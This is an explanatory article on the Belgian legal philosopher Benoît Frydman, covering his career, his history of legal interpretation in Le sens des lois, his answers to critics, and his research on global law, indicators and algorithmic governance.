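# Benoît Frydman: career, books and the Brussels School of legal philosophy

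## Who is Benoît Frydman, and how did his career develop?

Benoît Frydman is a Belgian jurist and legal philosopher. He is a full professor of law at the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and has long been a leading figure of its Perelman Centre for Legal Philosophy. He is known mainly for *Le sens des lois* ("The meaning of laws"), a history of the methods Western thinkers since ancient Greece have used to seek answers to legal questions, and for his later research on global law, which began with cases involving the internet. He uses "global law" to mean the view of law that a person takes when acting strategically where no single legal order, such as a state's, governs.

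On 16 March 2018, historians, lawyers and philosophers met for a day at the Université Panthéon-Assas in Paris to discuss Frydman's book *Le sens des lois*. The *Revue d'histoire des Facultés de droit* put their papers online as a special issue, *Lectures de… n° 4* (2022), in which Frydman answers ten of his readers over some forty-five pages. One of them, the legal historian Frédéric Audren, begins *Comment on écrit l'histoire* (2022) by admitting that the book impresses and intimidates him, and also leaves him with questions. Much of the book's appeal to such readers lies in its range, since Frydman studies legal reasoning alongside the rhetoric, theology, mathematics and philology of each period. His articles also cover a wide range of subjects. Among the most viewed on his page on the journals platform Cairn.info, *Benoît Frydman*, are pieces on competing global norms (2018), the judge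 in a global age (2017) and philosophers' interest in the American legal theorist Ronald Dworkin (2005).

Practising lawyers read him less. Rémy Libchaber, a specialist in private law, remarked in his paper for the Paris volume that his field had hardly noticed the book. In *Réponses de l'auteur* (2022), Frydman accepted that lawyers seldom read legal theory and put most of the blame on the theorists. Adapting an American joke about analytic philosophy, he wrote that some of them had managed to light up the darkest corners of the closet in which they had locked themselves. In his view, theorists who want lawyers to read them have to help with the questions lawyers must resolve, a conviction with a long history at his university.

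### The ULB, Perelman and some terms

The ULB prizes what it calls free examination, the principle that no authority puts a claim beyond question. In law this went with a distrust of abstract systems. According to a lecture announcement from Juris Diversitas (2013), prominent advocates and senior judges who held chairs in the law faculty rebuilt its teaching around case studies and judgments, so that students would learn law as it worked in practice. The announcement connects this reform with the pluralist and pragmatic philosophy of Eugène Dupréel, who taught Chaïm Perelman.

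Perelman (1912–1984) was a philosopher at the ULB. In 1958 he and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published the *Traité de l'argumentation*, the main statement of the new rhetoric. According to this theory, people settle practical and legal questions by addressing arguments to an audience, and formal proof cannot settle them. For example, a judge cannot calculate whether a delay was "reasonable". The judge weighs each side's arguments and chooses, and because there was a choice, the judge owes reasons for it to the parties, the public and other lawyers. Perelman added that a case is easy only as long as nobody contests it.

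Lawyers found Perelman's theory useful. In the memorial volume *Justice et argumentation* (1986), Haarscher and Ingber credit him with gathering many eminent jurists around him, both theorists and practitioners. His theory gave them a way to think about their work, which in turn kept his philosophy connected to the courts.

Perelman's chief target was normativism, the view that law is a system of norms that jurists should describe separately from facts and morals. Its best-known exponent was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whose *Reine Rechtslehre* ("Pure Theory of Law") appeared in 1934. For Kelsen, a judge who interprets a statute performs an act of will. The decision is valid because the constitution gave the judge power to decide the case, whether or not the judge's reading is the right one. Perelman thought this left out what a theory of law should explain. In a 1969 lecture in Paris,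 he complained that normativists distorted law on the pretext of studying it scientifically. Frydman largely sides with Perelman but rejects the old charge that Kelsen's theory helped to legitimise totalitarian regimes. He points out that Kelsen lost his chair at Cologne to the Nazis and remained their implacable enemy.

Two more terms help explain Frydman's later work. Legal order is the idea that the rules of law form one structured, coherent system, usually that of a state. The formal sources of law are the official channels, such as statutes and treaties, through which a rule gains recognition as law. A conventionally trained lawyer classifies rules by asking which order they belong to and which source they came from. Neither question helps much with a technical standard that a private body drafts and companies around the world follow. When Frydman and his colleagues began to study such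 rules, they found that the two concepts no longer worked. He credits his historical research with helping them to give up both.

Perelman founded the centre that now bears his name in 1967, together with the jurists Henri Buch and Paul Foriers. It joined the law faculty in 1982. In its research inventory, the Université libre de Bruxelles traces the centre's origins to the combination of Perelman's new rhetoric with the observation of legal practice, and lists legal methodology, legal logic, natural law and political philosophy among its subjects. The centre's members have taken part in a Belgian Ministry of Justice training programme for magistrates and have built a database on human rights. A Perelman Chair brings in a foreign professor each year. According to an older entry by the university, Frydman directs the series *Penser le droit* ("Thinking law"), which the centre's staff run for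 the Brussels publisher Bruylant, and his colleague Gregory Lewkowicz is its secretary.

### From the bar to a late doctorate

The fullest account of Frydman's career is his own, in his replies to the Paris readers. In it, he applies to himself the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey's argument that people construct the unity of their lives afterwards, from where they now stand. His dates and projects are easy enough to accept, but he is looking back over twenty-five years when he explains why he did things, and he often says that he had no such explanation at the time.

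Frydman trained as a lawyer at university and at the bar. He does not say when he graduated or was admitted as an advocate, or how long he practised. He recalls the teaching as very pragmatic and in keeping with the culture of the Brussels School, the line of jurists and philosophers around the ULB who study law through its practice and effects.

Frydman taught himself philosophy. As a young man he read the French structuralists, who analysed myths, languages and institutions as systems of differences more than as sequences of events: the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, the linguist Émile Benveniste, Georges Dumézil, Roland Barthes and, above all, Michel Foucault. He later took a similar approach to the history of legal interpretation, dividing it into separate models, each with its own procedure for producing answers, and comparing them in tables. He attributes the tables in particular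 to a short book by Marcel Detienne on the "masters of truth" of archaic Greece.

Stefan Goltzberg, a colleague at the centre who came to law from linguistics and philosophy, attributes his disagreements with Frydman to their different backgrounds, an explanation Frydman repeats without objecting. Goltzberg says he had tired of ambiguity in his first disciplines and was drawn to the rigour of law, while Frydman, a lawyer tied to the dry letter of texts, turned to philosophy to get free of it.

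He began his doctorate late, by his own account, but again gives no year. Soon afterwards, in 1995, he took over a transdisciplinary seminar and opened it with a cycle on the consequences of globalisation for law. He disliked the subject because it took him away from old books in libraries and into economic and technical questions that he found complicated and tedious and did not know what to make of. He could justify the work to himself only with a line of Sartre's about the need to think against oneself. He now suspects that his legal training was pushing him back towards the law of his own day whenever he grew too comfortable with hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation.

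He was already teaching by then. In 1996 the Belgian law review *Journal des Tribunaux* published his inaugural lecture for the ULB course on the theory of law, "Are there scientific revolutions in law?" The question came from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that a ruling paradigm determines which problems scientists may pose and which methods are acceptable. Frydman drew a good deal on that idea in his models of interpretation. When he reread *Le sens des lois* for the Paris volume, he was surprised to find Kuhn in only two footnotes and missing from the index, and he called this damning proof of an author's ingratitude.

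Frydman's thesis was a history of the models of interpretation. In *Reasoning, argumentation and legal interpretations*, the Université libre de Bruxelles lists it among the doctorates that came out of the Perelman Centre. The terms of his post required him to submit it to the law faculty, and he worried that historians would certainly not accept it as history and lawyers would probably not accept it as law. The examiners eventually reassured him, though some well-wishers told him the work was misnamed because it was not a history. He does not give the date of the defence. The thesis became *Le sens des lois*, which Bruylant reissued in a second edition in 2007 and a third in 2011.

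### The internet, Oxford and a second line of research

The seminar on globalisation needed a concrete subject, and one arose when the young bar association of Brussels asked Frydman to speak at a conference on the internet on 30 October 1997. His paper, "Quel droit pour l'Internet?" ("What law for the internet?"), takes up nearly forty pages of the published proceedings. He continued working on the subject at the University of Oxford, in a joint postdoctoral project with the ULB jurist Isabelle Rorive. He gives no years for the Oxford stay, but places it after the 1997 paper. There they compared cases, which he found plentiful and exciting. This time he welcomed the change from the long work on his thesis.

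From then on, Frydman did his research with a growing team at the Perelman Centre, moving from one field to the next. He acknowledges that they had no method worked out in advance. He studied cases as his teachers had taught him to, and tried not to decide too early which facts were legally relevant. He had started to call this a pragmatic approach, by which he meant studying norms as tools whose meaning lies in their practical effects. After some years, the doctoral students and younger members wanted to know what the approach required of them, if possible as a list of clear instructions. The group did more than ten years of case work before it had anything like a structured account of the approach.

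For most of that time he saw no link between the two halves of his work. *Le sens des lois* does not mention globalisation until the preface to the 2011 edition, where he announced a future tenth chapter on the form of legal reasoning emerging in a global, digital society, but said it was too soon to write it. He compares his surprise at finding the link to that of Proust's narrator, who learns at the end of the novel that two walks from his childhood meet, though he had always thought they led in opposite directions. In 2013, at Lewkowicz's suggestion, the group turned to the history of the Brussels School itself, and it was only then that Frydman came to see his own training as part of a tradition.

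Jean-Yves Chérot gives much the same account in *Le sens du Global Law* (2022). He follows Frydman from the book on interpretation to the research on global law, which Chérot considers very different in nature, at least at the start. Frydman replied that he had nothing to correct and little to add. Chérot is an old friend of Frydman's, so his account isn't independent, but he had read the work closely, including a text on theories of global law that Frydman never published.

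### Posts and honours

Frydman signs his 2022 replies as *professeur ordinaire*, the Belgian title for a full professor. He does not say when the ULB promoted him.

Sources differ on his position at the Perelman Centre. The Institut d'Études Humanitaires Internationales called him the centre's director in *Responsabilité sociale des entreprises* (2024), an announcement of a lecture in Aix-en-Provence on 26 March 2024. GTLS, a scholarly society for law and technology on whose committee he sits, lists him as the centre's president in *The Society*. Cairn.info lists him only as a researcher there. The bookseller Librairie Géosphère, in its author note *Isabelle Rorive*, gives the title of director to Rorive. The Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) names the jurist Arnaud Van Waeyenberge as the person in charge of the unit, both in its inventory and in his personal entry, *VAN WAEYENBERGE Arnaud*.

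Of the four titles, only the one from Aix is dated, so the order in which the directors served cannot be established. The Aix title deserves some trust because the lecture's host, Ludovic Hennebel, is on the Université libre de Bruxelles list of the centre's members and presumably knew who ran it. However, a lecture poster can carry an outdated title. President and director may also be separate offices, in which case Frydman could have been president while Rorive or Van Waeyenberge ran the centre from day to day. The evidence shows only that Frydman has served as both president and director, and that his hosts in Aix still regarded him as director in the spring of 2024.

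Frydman's main teaching connection abroad is with Sciences Po, the Paris university for the social sciences, where GTLS lists him as an affiliated professor without giving years or courses. The Sciences Po law school's course "Smart Law: Indicators, Algorithms and Big Data" is close to Frydman's interests, but Lewkowicz teaches it, according to the GTLS profile *Gregory Lewkowicz*, which also lists Lewkowicz's visiting professorships at HEC Paris and in Frankfurt.

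Aix-Marseille University has given Frydman an honorary doctorate, which the Institut d'Études Humanitaires Internationales and Cairn.info both mention without giving a year. His ties to the university go back to at least 1995, when its press published his article on reasoning by analogy in the courts. Chérot is an emeritus professor of public law there. Frydman returned in March 2024 and lectured on corporate social responsibility, which he presented as a global regulatory device whose development and results one could assess.

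## What does his history of legal interpretation argue, and how has he answered its critics?

In *Le sens des lois*, Frydman argues that there are several ways to read a legal text. Lawyers commonly assume that it has one correct meaning, which a careful reader can find in its words or its writer's intention, but he argues that this way of reading is fairly recent. In other periods, trained readers used other procedures to interpret authoritative texts and reached answers their contemporaries accepted as correct. In his replies to the Paris readers, Frydman describes the belief in a single exact meaning as the form dogmatism takes in interpretation, and says he wanted to combat it.

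The argument dates from the 1990s. In *Le sens d'un livre*, his preface to the Paris papers, Frydman (2022) recalls defending the work as a thesis in late December 1999, under the title *Les modèles juridiques d'interprétation*. He then set the manuscript aside for most of the time before the first edition came out in 2005, and changed little except the style.

Frydman says in the book's introduction that the project owes much to Foucault's *Les mots et les choses* (1966; *The Order of Things* in English). Foucault compared different fields of knowledge within the same period, rather than following one science through its discoveries. He looked for the common ground that determined in advance what people in any of those fields could think and say. Frydman does something similar for law, and calls the result for each period a model of interpretation. According to Audren, a model has four components: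 techniques, methods and procedures of interpretation, and a vision of law. Audren adds that Frydman uses this scheme only occasionally in the chapters.

A model in this sense is a set of instructions that lawyers have to follow if others are to accept their answers. Individuals can ignore the instructions, but they risk having their work rejected. Frydman's example is Georges Delisle, a professor of Roman law and advocate at Caen, who in 1847 published two thick volumes recommending the methods of ancient rhetoric. His colleagues had turned to philology by then, and the work had no success at the university or at the bar. Because individuals can depart from a model in this way, Frydman accepts Audren's suggestion that the models are closer to Kuhn's paradigms than to Foucault's episteme, the framework that limits what anyone in a period can think.

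### From text to decision

Goltzberg (2022) reprints the book's plan in *Le sens du Sens des lois*. The book has nine chapters in three parts, and each chapter covers one model except the seventh, which covers two. Frydman calls the second model "biblical", though in his replies he also calls it Talmudic or rabbinic.

The first part begins in the courts of Greece and Rome. Under the rhetorical model, an advocate draws on commonplaces, which are stock arguments arranged in opposing pairs, such as arguments for the letter of a law and arguments for its purpose. The opponent draws on the other half of each pair, and the judges decide who has persuaded them.

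Under the biblical model, the reader assumes that the text is perfect and its resources are inexhaustible. The rabbis worked by analogy and by rules of inference, one of which let them infer a provision's meaning from the surrounding passage. Liability for accidents is an example of how they reached decisions. The Book of Exodus deals with damage done by an ox, by grazing animals, by an open pit and by fire, and Talmudic jurists turned these into four categories, each with its own legal rules. If a cart injures someone, the jurist asks which category it most resembles, because none of them includes carts. A cart moves, like an ox and unlike a pit, so the jurist assigns it to "ox" and applies the rules for oxen. Frydman repeats a sage's warning that anyone who takes the Talmud's ox for a real ox has not begun to understand the law.

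The patristic model comes from the writings of the Church Fathers, who ranked the spirit of a text above its letter. They rejected both Roman law and the biblical commandments in favour of Christian charity, and Frydman calls their model anti-legal. The scholastic model belongs to the medieval universities, where scholars had to deal with respected authorities who contradicted one another. In an exercise called the disputed question, a master posed a question, set out the authorities on each side and looked for an answer that reconciled them. Frydman credits the faculties of civil and canon law with inventing this exercise, which most other disciplines then copied for centuries.

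In all these older models, readers expected a text to have several meanings and argued about them. In the second part of the book, the moderns reject both habits. Seventeenth-century jurists who followed the geometric model wanted to reason as mathematicians did, deducing rules from principles. The judge's task became a syllogism, with the rule and the facts as premises and the judgment as the conclusion, which left no place for interpretation. The penal reformer Cesare Beccaria wanted to forbid judges to interpret at all, arguing that they were not legislators.

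Interpretation returned in the nineteenth century with the philological model, which made it a science of what the author had meant. Its method goes back to Spinoza's work on the Bible. The reader masters the language of the text, restores its order and establishes its exact sense, then studies the circumstances in which the author wrote and how later generations received the work. Frydman applies this model to both the French commentators on the Civil Code and Friedrich Carl von Savigny's German Historical School, which historians usually contrast. He groups them because both decided cases by going back to the source of a rule, which the French looked for in its wording and the Germans in its history. Audren says that this chapter changed how he saw the period. The chapter also undermines the idea that the French method was simply a product of the Code, since Germany had no civil code until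 1900.

Under the sociological model, the judge identifies the interests at stake in a dispute and weighs them. Economic analysis of law takes this to its extreme by turning the weighing into calculation.

The third part covers the twentieth century. Kelsen and the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart represent the normativist model. Kelsen held that a judge's reading is an act of will, and Hart that judges simply apply the rule in clear cases and must use discretion in borderline ones. The pragmatic model builds on Perelman's new rhetoric and treats the older methods as arguments that either side may use. One advocate may appeal to the coherence of the legal order, and another to the legislator's intention or the balance of interests. The judge chooses between these arguments and gives reasons.

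Frydman noticed that, from the seventeenth century onwards, models that rely on interpretation alternate with models meant to replace it with calculation. He finds this pattern intriguing but warns against making too much of it. He was more surprised that his readers ignored another of his conclusions, that the division between common law and civil law matters very little to the history of theories of interpretation.

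### Missing jurists and a missing century

Aldo Schiavone, a historian of Roman law in Rome, wrote in *B. Frydman et les juristes romains* (2022) that reading the book had caused him a certain suffering. He found fewer than twelve lines in it on the Roman jurists. Yet these jurists had debated for more than a century how far they could extend a rule by analogy, and one of them, Celsus, had condemned judging on a fragment of a statute without considering the whole. Schiavone blamed his own discipline for failing to make itself heard.

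Frydman answered that he was writing about theories of interpretation, not lawyers' practice. The Roman jurists left no treatise on interpretation, but writers on rhetoric left several, so he used those. This explains his choice but does not fully answer the objection, because Schiavone had already conceded that there was no treatise and had argued that the jurists' great commentaries, taken together, amounted to one. The Talmud, too, is largely a record of jurists discussing cases, and Frydman was willing to reconstruct a model from it. He could have replied to Schiavone that the rabbis, unlike the Romans, set out explicit rules of interpretation, but he did not.

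In *La Renaissance dans Le sens des lois* (2022), the legal historian Xavier Prévost objected that Frydman passes from the medieval schools to the seventeenth century with only a few lines on the humanists in between. Prévost compared the steps of Spinoza's method with those of Jacques Cujas (1522–1590), who worked on Roman legal texts a century earlier, and found them almost identical. Another humanist, Hugues Doneau (1527–1591), had arranged the law into a logical system well before the geometric model supposedly began. The decisive break with medieval thought may therefore have come in the sixteenth century.

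Frydman admitted the fault, calling the omission an easy way out that his limited knowledge of the period explained but could not justify. He would still not give the humanists their own chapter, because he places each model in the period when it came to dominate legal culture, regardless of when it was invented. Scholars can nearly always find a precursor. Maimonides, for example, wrote a systematic code of the 613 biblical commandments in the twelfth century.

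This rule is reasonable, and it accounts for Spinoza's appearance in a chapter on the nineteenth century. It also requires Frydman to show which methods dominated in each period, but Audren doubts that Spinoza had much influence in his own day, or that enough people between the wars knew Kelsen's work for him to represent the period. Frydman accepts that current research on the Renaissance may force him to redraw the stages of his history.

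### The quarrel with Kelsen

Frydman's hostile chapter on normativism continues an old quarrel in Brussels. In 1935, a year after Kelsen's *Reine Rechtslehre* appeared, Georges Cornil, who taught Roman law at the ULB, published a review that Frydman says looks like a refutation. Perelman took up the attack after the war. Frydman himself objects that normativism condemns lawyers to silence, gives them no test for telling a just judgment from a wicked one, and so leaves the law to those in power. He admits that constantly repeating a criticism does not make it right.

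David Soldini (2022), in *La méthode scientifique et l'étude du droit*, took Kelsen's side. He denied that normativism had collapsed after the war or that it bore any moral responsibility for totalitarianism, and Frydman conceded both points. Kelsen and Hart's approach dominated the post-war decades, when Perelman and his colleagues were a tiny minority.

The remaining charge was silence about justice, which Soldini regards as a normal consequence of scientific method. He cites the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who observed that the scientific picture of the world contains nothing about red or blue, bitter or sweet, good or evil. A jurist who describes the law scientifically must likewise leave out whether it is just. The jurist may still campaign against a law, but only as a participant, without the authority of science.

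Frydman judged normativism by its own claim to be a science. Scientists make claims that experience can refute, and he thinks experience refutes a central claim of normativists, that norms exist only as parts of a system. The concept of a legal system appeared late in history, and in everyday life people regulate their conduct by isolated promises, one-off orders and provisional compromises. If normativists answer that these count as law only when a state backs them, they are assuming what they have to prove. Frydman also asked how a science of observable facts could place norms in a separate world of "ought". Kelsen later paid more attention to the effects of norms, but Frydman could not see how anyone could measure those effects and keep the theory pure.

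The last of these points is a real difficulty for Kelsen. The argument about systems is less conclusive. Systems of norms could have existed before anyone had a concept of them, so the concept's late appearance does not prove that earlier norms stood alone. Whether an isolated promise is law depends on how one defines law, which observation cannot settle. Frydman also rejected Soldini's division between observers and participants, arguing that everyone takes part in practical questions and that refusing to judge is itself an ethical position. Soldini could accept this and still ask lawyers to say when they are describing the law and when they are trying to change it.

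Finally, Frydman argues that normativism left opponents of totalitarian regimes short of legal arguments, a narrower charge than the old one about totalitarianism. He names no lawyer who lacked arguments because of the theory, and he himself describes Kelsen as the main jurist to have fought the theories of the Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt.

### The letter of the law

Goltzberg objects to the pragmatic model on different grounds. He defends what he calls moderate literalism, the view that a judge should follow the letter of the law unless there is a very good reason not to. He believes that this preference for the letter is typical of legal reading across cultures. English law, for example, tolerates loopholes, which let people rely on the words of a rule to defeat its purpose. He thinks Frydman missed this preference because most of Frydman's models come from outside the law.

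Goltzberg also thinks that Frydman generalises from hard cases. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn had listed contradictory maxims of interpretation, one confining a statute to its text and another letting courts go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. In a hard case, a judge can use either. But easy cases seldom reach the higher courts, so those courts' decisions are an unrepresentative sample. Goltzberg argues that in the many easy cases, the text normally prevails.

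Frydman convincingly answers the charge that his models are not legal. Greek and Roman advocates used the rhetorical model in court, the Talmud is mainly about law, and jurists created the scholastic method. Only the patristic model clearly fits Goltzberg's description. Frydman adds that the term "literal meaning" has changed in sense over time, citing the scholar Ada Neschke-Hentschke, who distinguishes five successive senses.

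Goltzberg had written that in legal systems built on cases, lawyers can apply a rule to a new case only by setting aside its context. Frydman took this as a defence of literal reading and replied that a jurist who treats a cart as an ox is doing the opposite. The example shows that someone can be bound by a text without reading it literally. It is a weaker objection to what Goltzberg wrote, because the jurist has set aside nearly everything about the ox. Goltzberg (2016), in *Système d'écriture, littéralité, herméneutique biblique et talmudique*, had also already distinguished two senses of "the letter" in Jewish law, the written character and the literal meaning. The cart is more useful to Frydman as an example of a gap in the text. The text does not mention carts, so the advice to follow its letter does not help the jurist, and Frydman thinks that most interpretation by judges is of this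 kind.

Frydman is less persuasive on easy cases. He replied that officials often settle them in bulk by applying an administrative standard that may depart spectacularly from the words of the statute. If so, the letter of the law does not prevail even in easy cases. However, he gave no example, and he added that such decisions express administrative reason more than legal reason, which excludes the very cases Goltzberg wanted to count. Neither of them offered figures on how often ordinary decisions follow the letter, which is an empirical question.

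### Whose models are they?

Audren asked whether the models belonged to people in the past or to the historian who describes them. Frydman replied that they belonged to the historian. He said he had built them in the present for present purposes, and that one could fairly say he had invented them. He also admitted that he had followed no strict rule in choosing his authors. He had come across many of them during his research, and his tastes had played a part. He accepted that this weakened his demonstration and encouraged others to try to refute it.

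Another reader, the philosopher Pierre-Yves Quiviger, asked whether some timeless concept of legal interpretation made the comparison possible. Frydman thought not, because he compares the models by their function, which is to produce an answer to a legal question. He concedes that the models based on calculation would be excluded if the answer also had to come from an authoritative text, as most people would expect of interpretation.

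Frydman had more trouble defending the breaks between models. Audren observed that he hardly explains why one model gives way to another, and that their dates overlap. Normativist authors range from the logician Gottlob Frege, born in 1848, to Hart, who died in 1992, and that period also covers much of the sociological and pragmatic models. Frydman rejected the use of birth and death dates because he dates a model by when it was dominant. He said that leaving out the transitions was a choice of method and implied no view about what had happened. He now regards normativism and pragmatism as products of the same turn towards language in philosophy, and sees close links between the sociological and pragmatic models that he did not know about when he wrote the book. He also pointed out that authors tend to exaggerate their differences from rivals. The Church Fathers, for example, attacked the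 rhetoricians and the rabbis while borrowing freely from both.

This is hard to reconcile with the book. In a passage of the introduction that Prévost quotes, Frydman says that the breaks between successive visions of law were "generally brutal", which is a claim about the past. If the breaks look sharp because of his method, he cannot also present their sharpness as a finding. His main thesis does not depend on sharp breaks, since overlapping models also show that there is more than one way to read a text, but his account of a series of revolutions is harder to defend.

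Audren and the legal historian Anne-Sophie Chambost also noticed that the book seems designed to show the superiority of the pragmatic model. Audren compared the model's place to the end of history in Hegel, with all the earlier methods reconciled in the last one, which is an awkward ending for a book against dominant models. Frydman could not remember intending this, but he found the criticism obvious when he reread the book. He attributed the design partly to the thesis format, which requires an author to prove something, and partly to the Brussels School's obsession with persuading people. He thought it also reflected the hopes of the period after the Cold War, when a liberal world society based on human rights and open discussion seemed possible. He later promised a chapter on global law, which would make the pragmatic model second to last.

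## What does he mean by global law, and where do indicators and algorithms fit in?

By 2022, eleven years after announcing the chapter on global law, Frydman had still not written it. In his replies to the Paris readers, he explained that theorists had already written too much about the globalisation of law, often recycling older schools of thought and using the same examples. He thinks global law is a new model of legal reasoning, but that scholars can build that model only from many close studies of the devices that lawyers and regulators now use. His own definition of global law came from case studies, the first about the internet.

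### From websites to credit ratings

People who post illegal material online are often anonymous or abroad, so governments put pressure on intermediaries, the companies that host websites or connect users to them. In 2002, Frydman and Rorive published an article on this practice in Europe and the United States. In 2004, Frydman proposed co-regulation, in which public authorities and private actors share the work of regulating, as a possible model for global governance. In 2007, he and four colleagues published a book applying the idea to companies' responsibilities.

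According to Chérot, the group next studied ICANN, the Californian body that coordinates the internet's domain names, and the technical standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It went on to accounting standards, credit rating agencies and the regulation of government debt. In all these fields, norms from outside the usual sources of law had large effects. A credit rating, for example, is formally only an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, but a government with a poor rating pays more to borrow.

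### The Yahoo case

Chérot names the Yahoo case as a starting point for the internet research. In 2000, two French associations sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, and French criminal law forbids the public display of Nazi insignia. They sued Yahoo rather than the sellers, who were scattered and hard to reach. Yahoo answered that a French court had no authority over a site run from California, and that it could not tell which visitors were in France. Experts appointed by the judge estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70% of French users from their internet addresses. In November, the judge gave Yahoo three months to block access from France, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

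Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, and won in 2001. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2006 without deciding the free speech question. Yahoo had already banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether in January 2001, but denied that the French ruling was the reason.

Frydman's method starts from what happened in practice. A lawyer who asks instead which rule was valid gets one answer in Paris and another in California. In 2017 Frydman and his colleague Caroline Bricteux edited *Les défis du droit global* ("The challenges of global law"), a collection of studies by the Perelman Centre's team. In his introduction, which Chérot (2019) quotes in *Le droit en contexte global*, Frydman advises researchers who face contradictory rules to work out the combined effect of the parties' strategies and to look for a "control point",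 an actor with the position or the tools to impose rules and decisions on others.

In this case the control point was Yahoo. The judge could not reach the sellers but could threaten the company, and company policy ended up governing the auctions. The policy applied to Americans too, although their own law allowed the sales. The case also shows why it is difficult to judge norms by their effects. Yahoo may have changed its policy because of the judgment, bad publicity or both, and its denial does not settle the matter.

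Bricteux found similar pressure on the companies that register domain names. When the authorities cannot reach the author of an illegal site, they may ask the registrar to act as a kind of police. She considers an international agency neither a desirable nor a realistic alternative. The control point varies by field, and in migration it is still the state.

### Four premises and a point of view

Frydman set out the theory behind this method in a text on pragmatic theories of global law. The book it was meant for never appeared, but Chérot published long extracts from the text. In them, Frydman identifies four premises that he believes legal pragmatists shared throughout the twentieth century.

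Frydman's pragmatic approach has two core premises, that norms are tools and that their meaning lies in their effects. Researchers should therefore look more at how people apply a rule than at where it came from. From this he derives a third premise, that official form is not decisive, so lawyers should also study norms that no official body issued. The fourth is that norms come out of social struggles whose results are open, which makes law unstable and never finished. Pragmatists therefore reject the idea that law is a complete and coherent system.

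Frydman concludes that law can exist without a legal order. In his view, a legal order is an artificial way to tidy up how people represent law, and rules rest directly on the society they regulate. He had already argued against relying on legal order and formal sources in "Comment penser le droit global ?" ("How should one think about global law?"), a paper he gave in Aix in 2010. It appeared in 2012 in Chérot and Frydman's collection *La science du droit dans la globalisation*. In the title of his chapter in the same volume, Frédéric Rouvière calls the globalisation of law a theoretically useless idea.

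If there is no world legal order, "global law" must mean something else. Frydman explores two approaches. One is to suppose that a global society exists and must have its own law. The other is to start from the people and companies involved, who look at each legal order from the outside and play one against another. This second approach leads him to define global law as first of all a participant's point of view. Yahoo took this view when it treated French law as a threat and a Californian court as a refuge.

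Frydman recommends that researchers take an opportunist's point of view and ask what such a person would do with a rule. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had similarly proposed looking at law through the eyes of a "bad man", who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Frydman denies that this is cynical, since advocates do much the same for their clients and researchers need this point of view to predict a rule's consequences.

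Defining global law as a point of view gives Frydman a good answer to anyone who says that it cannot exist without a world state. But nobody can obey or break a point of view, and he often uses the same term for the norms themselves. Frydman (2014), in *Petit manuel pratique de droit global*, a short guide for general readers, describes global law as something that thousands of hands weave and undo every day as people struggle for their interests and values. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Global Law*, from the same year, he writes that it changes the forms and scope of norms, as well as the institutions that create and enforce them. The two senses are compatible, because people who take the strategic view help to produce the norms, but each sense calls for different evidence. Yahoo's conduct is enough to show that companies take a global view of law, but showing that a new kind of law has emerged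 would require much more evidence.

### A method for lawyers who want results

In *Les défis du droit global*, Frydman gave the younger members of his team something like the list of instructions they had wanted, in eight points. Researchers begin with a social problem, gather facts and draw on other disciplines. They analyse the conflicting values, interests and strategies, compare legal systems, and identify the effective norms and control points. They then evaluate their findings and propose improvements.

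Caroline Lequesne-Roth's chapter on government debt illustrates the method. When a state cannot repay its bonds, creditors who refuse a settlement can obstruct it for everyone else, and no world bankruptcy court exists to overrule them. Lawyers and institutions responded by putting "collective action clauses" into bond contracts to help creditors act together. A search limited to statutes and treaties could easily have missed this solution, because it consists of contract terms.

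Frydman allows researchers to work for a cause, and even to act as lawyers in the disputes they study, as long as they state their aim and do not bias the evidence. Chérot expects this to reopen the argument about scientific neutrality. The conditions are sensible but hard to enforce, since researchers who want a certain outcome may choose favourable cases without noticing.

The English legal theorist William Twining distrusts what he calls "g-words", such as "global" and "globalisation", because writers use them loosely. Chérot, who edited the 2012 collection with Frydman, considers this warning and finds that the book does not use them loosely. He is clearly right about the internet, climate change and banking. The chapters on discrimination and migration are less convincing examples, because both rely heavily on the case law of two European courts.

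### Indicators, benchmarks and algorithms

Some of the norms the group studied, such as indicators, do not look like rules. An indicator is a measure or ranking that shows how a company or country compares with others. It steers conduct without requiring or forbidding anything, leaving investors, customers or officials to react to the comparison. In 2014 Frydman and Van Waeyenberge edited a book on the subject, *Gouverner par les standards et les indicateurs* ("Governing by standards and indicators"). Frydman's chapter, "Taking standards and indicators seriously", is more than sixty pages long.

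In a study of workers' rights in *Les défis du droit global*, Lewkowicz explains how such measures can work. The International Labour Organization's standards often had little effect. Multinational companies then promised to respect them and make their suppliers do the same. Workers and campaigners can use contract or consumer law to bring these promises before national courts. Other organisations publish measures of how companies treat workers, so that markets can punish the worst.

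Indicators can also do harm. After the banking crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe relied on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with an imagined shock. Pauline Bégasse de Dhaem argues in the same book that society is too complex and uncertain for such predictions to be reliable. Banks that pass may also feel less responsible for managing their own risks.

In 2011 Frydman thought that this managerial way of governing might become the tenth model in his history of legal reasoning. The international lawyer Hervé Ascensio (2022), in *L’interprétation en droit international public à la lumière du Sens des lois*, points out that Frydman's preface also left open the possibility that judges and legal systems would gradually converge on common principles. In his 2022 replies, Frydman emphasized management and technology.

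There he traces the change to two causes. People and companies can now escape a state's jurisdiction, so regulators, including those who work for states, must find ways to regulate without sovereign power. Information technology has shaped their response, which Frydman calls digital governance by data. This involves systematically collecting data, evaluating it against benchmarks, which he says tend to replace rules, and using algorithms to carry out the result automatically. A delivery platform would work like this if it recorded every journey, compared each courier's times with a target and automatically offered less work to the slowest.

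Frydman calls the result "algorithmic law" and counts it among the models that reject interpretation as the rational way to apply law. This would put the tenth model with the geometric one, on the side of calculation. He also remarks that philosophers have largely given up trying to turn ordinary language into a formal system, while computer scientists have revived the project in the hope of creating a new kind of legal code, based more on numbers than on letters. But an algorithm does not remove the need for interpretation. On the delivery platform, someone has to decide whether a courier held up by a closed road counts as slow. The programmer decides this in advance, whereas a judge would decide it afterwards, with the courier present.

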